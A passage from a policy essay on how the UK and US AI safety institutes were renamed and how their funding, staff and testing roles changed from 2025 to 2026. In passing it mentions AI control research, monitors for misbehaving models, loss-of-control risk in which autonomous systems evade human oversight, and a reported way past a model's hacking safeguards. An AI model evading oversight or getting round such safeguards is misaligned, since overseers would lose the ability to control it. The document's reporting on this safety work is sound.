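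The institute might still have survived under its old name. Axios also reported that it had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, earlier in the year, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Members of both parties valued it. Axios expected the administration's funding for NIST, the centre's parent agency, to be a better guide to the administration's priorities than the centre's name.

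The British institute's own government was not threatening to close it, but it needed the consent of American companies, which owned most of the models it wanted to test. Just before the renaming, Kyle told The Times that he intended to make testing before release compulsory and was confident that Trump would not object. If a friendlier name had helped him pass that law, the change would have been worth accepting for people worried about catastrophe, but no such law followed.

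Writers disagreed about how well the new names would predict the institutes' work. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, wrote that language is "never neutral" in AI governance, and read the American renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Carson, in his remark about the title above the door, seemed to expect the name to be a poor guide to the work.

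Carvao's argument is stronger for the American announcement, because staff can use a list of tasks to judge which work they can defend to their superiors. A subject missing from the list is easy to drop without an announcement. In Britain, a reader who relied on the press release would have misjudged the institute's work. The release mentioned neither loss of control nor alignment (making AI behave as intended), but Irving described the institute's research on both when he wrote about his time there in 2026.

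## What happened to the work after the names changed

The British institute's alignment researchers continued much the same work. Two weeks before Kyle announced the new name, Irving and his co-authors had posted a sketch of a safety case for AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. In April 2025 they posted on how to test such safeguards as AI agents approach superintelligence, and in May the alignment team published a research agenda. The posts appear together on Irving's LessWrong page, where his profile still listed his employer as the "AI Safety Institute" months after the change.

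Readers gave the agenda 113 points. In August they gave only 29 to a post about the team's new fund for outside research, though the fund had more than £15 million to spend.

### The Alignment Project

The institute had launched this fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with backing from governments, companies and charities. Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's announcement. The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* welcomed the launch as "yet another endorsement" of the problem's legitimacy. But an EA Forum contributor wrote in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* that £15 million "doesn't seem huge", and was presumably less than the foundation Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year.

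UK AISI received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible on its own account, which should make deception less likely. Economists at Yale and MIT received funding to study how the rules and incentives around an AI system shape its behaviour. A Stanford group is working on a training method with more predictable results. None of these projects concerns criminals or terrorists, whom the 2025 press release had put first.

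By February 2026 new partners had brought the fund to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, about a fifth. The money goes to outside researchers, but the arrangement is still awkward because the institute running the programme tests OpenAI's models. Joseph Bloom, who leads a team at the institute, defended its incentives more generally in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*. He argued that many senior staff could already be working at a leading AI company and had chosen not to, so they had little reason to flatter one in the hope of a job. He saw pressures both to overstate and to understate risks, and thought they roughly cancelled out. Bloom was recruiting at the time, and his argument about jobs doesn't settle whether a company's grants could influence the institute.

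UK AISI's staff had found a way to describe loss of control in the language of the institute's new name. *Our priority research areas*, which sets out the fund's scope, invited work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems" and set two challenges. One was to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security", even when the systems try to do them. The other was to design systems that do not try. Both challenges concern systems that attempt something harmful, so they do not easily cover a model that causes harm by mistake, for example by mismanaging a reservoir.

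UK AISI had promised to open a second round of applications to its fund, The Alignment Project, in the summer of 2026. By August, the institute had written on the fund's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there. One possible reason is that several members of the alignment team, which had run the fund, had just left.

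### Loss of control inside the institute

Irving, then chief scientist, described the institute's own research on a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. The work centred on the catastrophic risks of biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Two teams were testing how well models were aligned. One tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the other used statistics to find which circumstances lead models to do "sketchy things".

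Part of the aim was to persuade other officials. Irving said people elsewhere in the British government, and in other governments, had pushed back against the idea that AI systems might escape control, so his colleagues wanted to give them as much evidence as they could. Although the institute had retreated from work on bias in 2025, it still had staff working on harms to society, such as AI that manipulates people or makes them emotionally dependent.

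In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he was leaving, Irving also describes progress outside the institute. When the institute began its research on AI control, no developer had control safeguards in place, but by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were running monitors to catch misbehaving models. Irving was pleased but did not claim that the institute had caused this.

Ministers eventually spoke about loss of control as plainly as researchers did. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The government said it would consider strengthening a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities against this risk. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to AI agent incidents, which could spread faster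 than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

### Irving and some of his team leave

Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving, for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit. He had "mixed feelings" about going and little bad to say about the institute. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that it was his favourite job so far, and that the friction of working inside government had in many ways decreased because good results had earned the staff more freedom. He thought the room for governments to act on AI had shrunk after he joined but had recently "expanded enormously". He would stay on as an adviser and was looking for someone to take his old job, so this too was partly an advertisement.

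When he left Google DeepMind for the institute, he had believed that most of the technical safety work he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which have the models and the computing power. He now called this "a bad take", because safety teams at the companies tended to pursue a narrow range of ideas, and independent groups could try others. He wrote that some of the institute's work was valuable because it happened inside the British government, and some simply because talented people were doing it independently.

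By mid-June Irving had founded a group to do more independent research. Clark (2026) reported in his newsletter, *Import AI 461*, that researchers from the institute's alignment team had joined forces with Timaeus, a small group working on the theory of how AI systems learn, to launch Sequent. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a friend's start-up was already using the first name, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

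The launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, names Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the alignment team among the founders and says more of the team's researchers were joining. The founders hoped to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They wanted mathematical reasons to expect that a superintelligent system would be safe before anyone trained it, and did not think the AI companies' mainly experimental methods would provide them. They wanted to stay outside those companies partly because they "might need to yell" if alignment turned out to be very hard.

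The founders were arguing against joining a company, and they did not complain about the British government or the institute's name. But civil servants can't speak out much either. Irving had declined to give the podcast host a probability of disaster, saying that as a civil servant he did not give numbers.

Money probably mattered more than the renamings. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes support from the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, worth more than four times the entire Alignment Project. An EA Forum contributor was right to think £15 million looked small beside private funding.

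On *Sequent*, the LessWrong copy of the launch post, one commenter called the agenda "genuinely promising", and others suggested people to hire and subjects to add. None asked what the British institute would lose. Its best-known alignment researcher and at least two of his colleagues left, and the founders did not say how many of the team had stayed. In August the fund's website still offered grant winners help from "AISI's Alignment team". Bloom's group, which works on model transparency, was hiring in the spring, according to the UK AISI job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

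### New managers, same lack of power

The institute's management also changed. In 2025 the institute chose Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His appointment could have supported fears that "security" meant handing the institute to the intelligence services. But he returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that his successor was Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped set up the original institute.

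The government abolished the science department that summer and moved AI policy, along with its dealings with the institute, to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*). In September, Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's people were now closer to the prime minister than they had been under the old name.

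The renamed institutes still couldn't make a company hand over a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) called Britain's institute "highly effective" and credited its testing before release with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but they also warned that a system built on the goodwill of AI companies was under threat. The old name would not have prevented Anthropic's refusal that September.

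The British record supports Hogarth's broad meaning of "security". Research on loss of control continued under the new name, and the institute paid other people to do more of it, so the name was a poor guide to the work. It is harder to say whether the new name protected the institute, but the losses since then have other explanations. Irving moved for his family, a private foundation could offer his new group far more money, and Parliament had not given the institute a right to test anything.

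### Washington argues over who should test models

In the United States, the renamed centre seemed to be making progress in May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. The announcement then disappeared from the government's website. Cat Zakrzewski, a Washington Post reporter, attributed this to sensitivities in the White House cyber office during a fight over control of testing.

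Mowshowitz reprinted the missing text in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* and tried to explain the fight. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. Several parts of the government then wanted a say in testing. The White House cyber office proposed a large new testing centre under the director of national intelligence. Officials at the Commerce Department, which already had CAISI, opposed it in what one person described to the Post as a "knife fight".

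Mowshowitz did not like either side's claim. He thought Commerce was too concerned with ordinary business interests to stay focused on the danger, and that the intelligence agencies might use the tests to gain an advantage over rival countries or to gather power they would never give back. But he had little sympathy for officials who complained about the agencies' ambitions, because they could have built up the "industry-friendly Commerce version" when they had the chance. He blamed the shock over Mythos largely on CAISI being "severely underfunded".

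Other writers he quoted were more optimistic. When asked about White House talk of reviewing models as regulators review new drugs, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI catastrophe, replied that "policy stances can turn on a dime" once people recognise the dangers. Wildeford found it "unironically cool" that parts of the White House were competing to manage AI risk. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in that White House, replied, "oh you sweet thing."

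The legal scholar Jessica Tillipman doubted that any company without an interest in government contracts would accept CAISI's terms for voluntary testing, which included testing models with weakened safeguards. Mowshowitz thought the companies were happy to accept because the tests would not slow them down much, and cooperating would earn them goodwill and make compulsory approval less likely. If he was right, the agreements gave CAISI access to models without much influence over their release.

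Mowshowitz also complained that officials like Emil Michael treated hacking as a unique problem and could not imagine other capabilities causing similar shocks. Michael, a senior defence official, had said that "the Mythos moment is really a cyber moment". Mowshowitz's complaint was close to the fear behind the aeroplane comparison in 2025.

### The centre loses its role and its voice

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that the executive order of 2 June 2026 divided the testing among several national security organisations, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

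The government was becoming more willing to intervene. On 12 June it used export controls, a power the testing centre did not have, to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. To comply, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way past the model's safeguards against hacking. The newsletter's writers thought a government prepared to do this might also forbid other hazardous activities, such as fully automating AI research, which they linked to loss of control.

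CAISI also could not keep a director. In April the government hired one and fired him within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

Congress was more supportive. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill was written by Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had proposed a new name in 2024. It would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, compared with up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then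 withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

In August members of Congress began asking why the evaluations had stopped appearing. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

In November, after the centre had become CAISSI, the Associated Press reported in a story on ABC News that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously. Some critics feared that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

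The centre had lost its publications and two directors before it got the "Super Intelligence" name, so that name does not explain most of this. The 2025 name is a more plausible cause. Lutnick had described the centre's work mostly as national security, which may have made it easier for the security agencies to claim. But the agencies would probably have got involved because of Mythos whatever the centre was called. With a tiny budget and no settled leadership, the centre was badly placed to resist them.

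Transformer hoped that a less divisive name would protect the centre politically, and the results have been mixed. The centre survived and won votes from both parties, but this did not secure it a central role or the freedom to publish. It is harder to establish now than in 2025 whether its staff still study loss of control. Lutnick's phrase "such as" left room for that work, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has done it while the evaluations stay unpublished.
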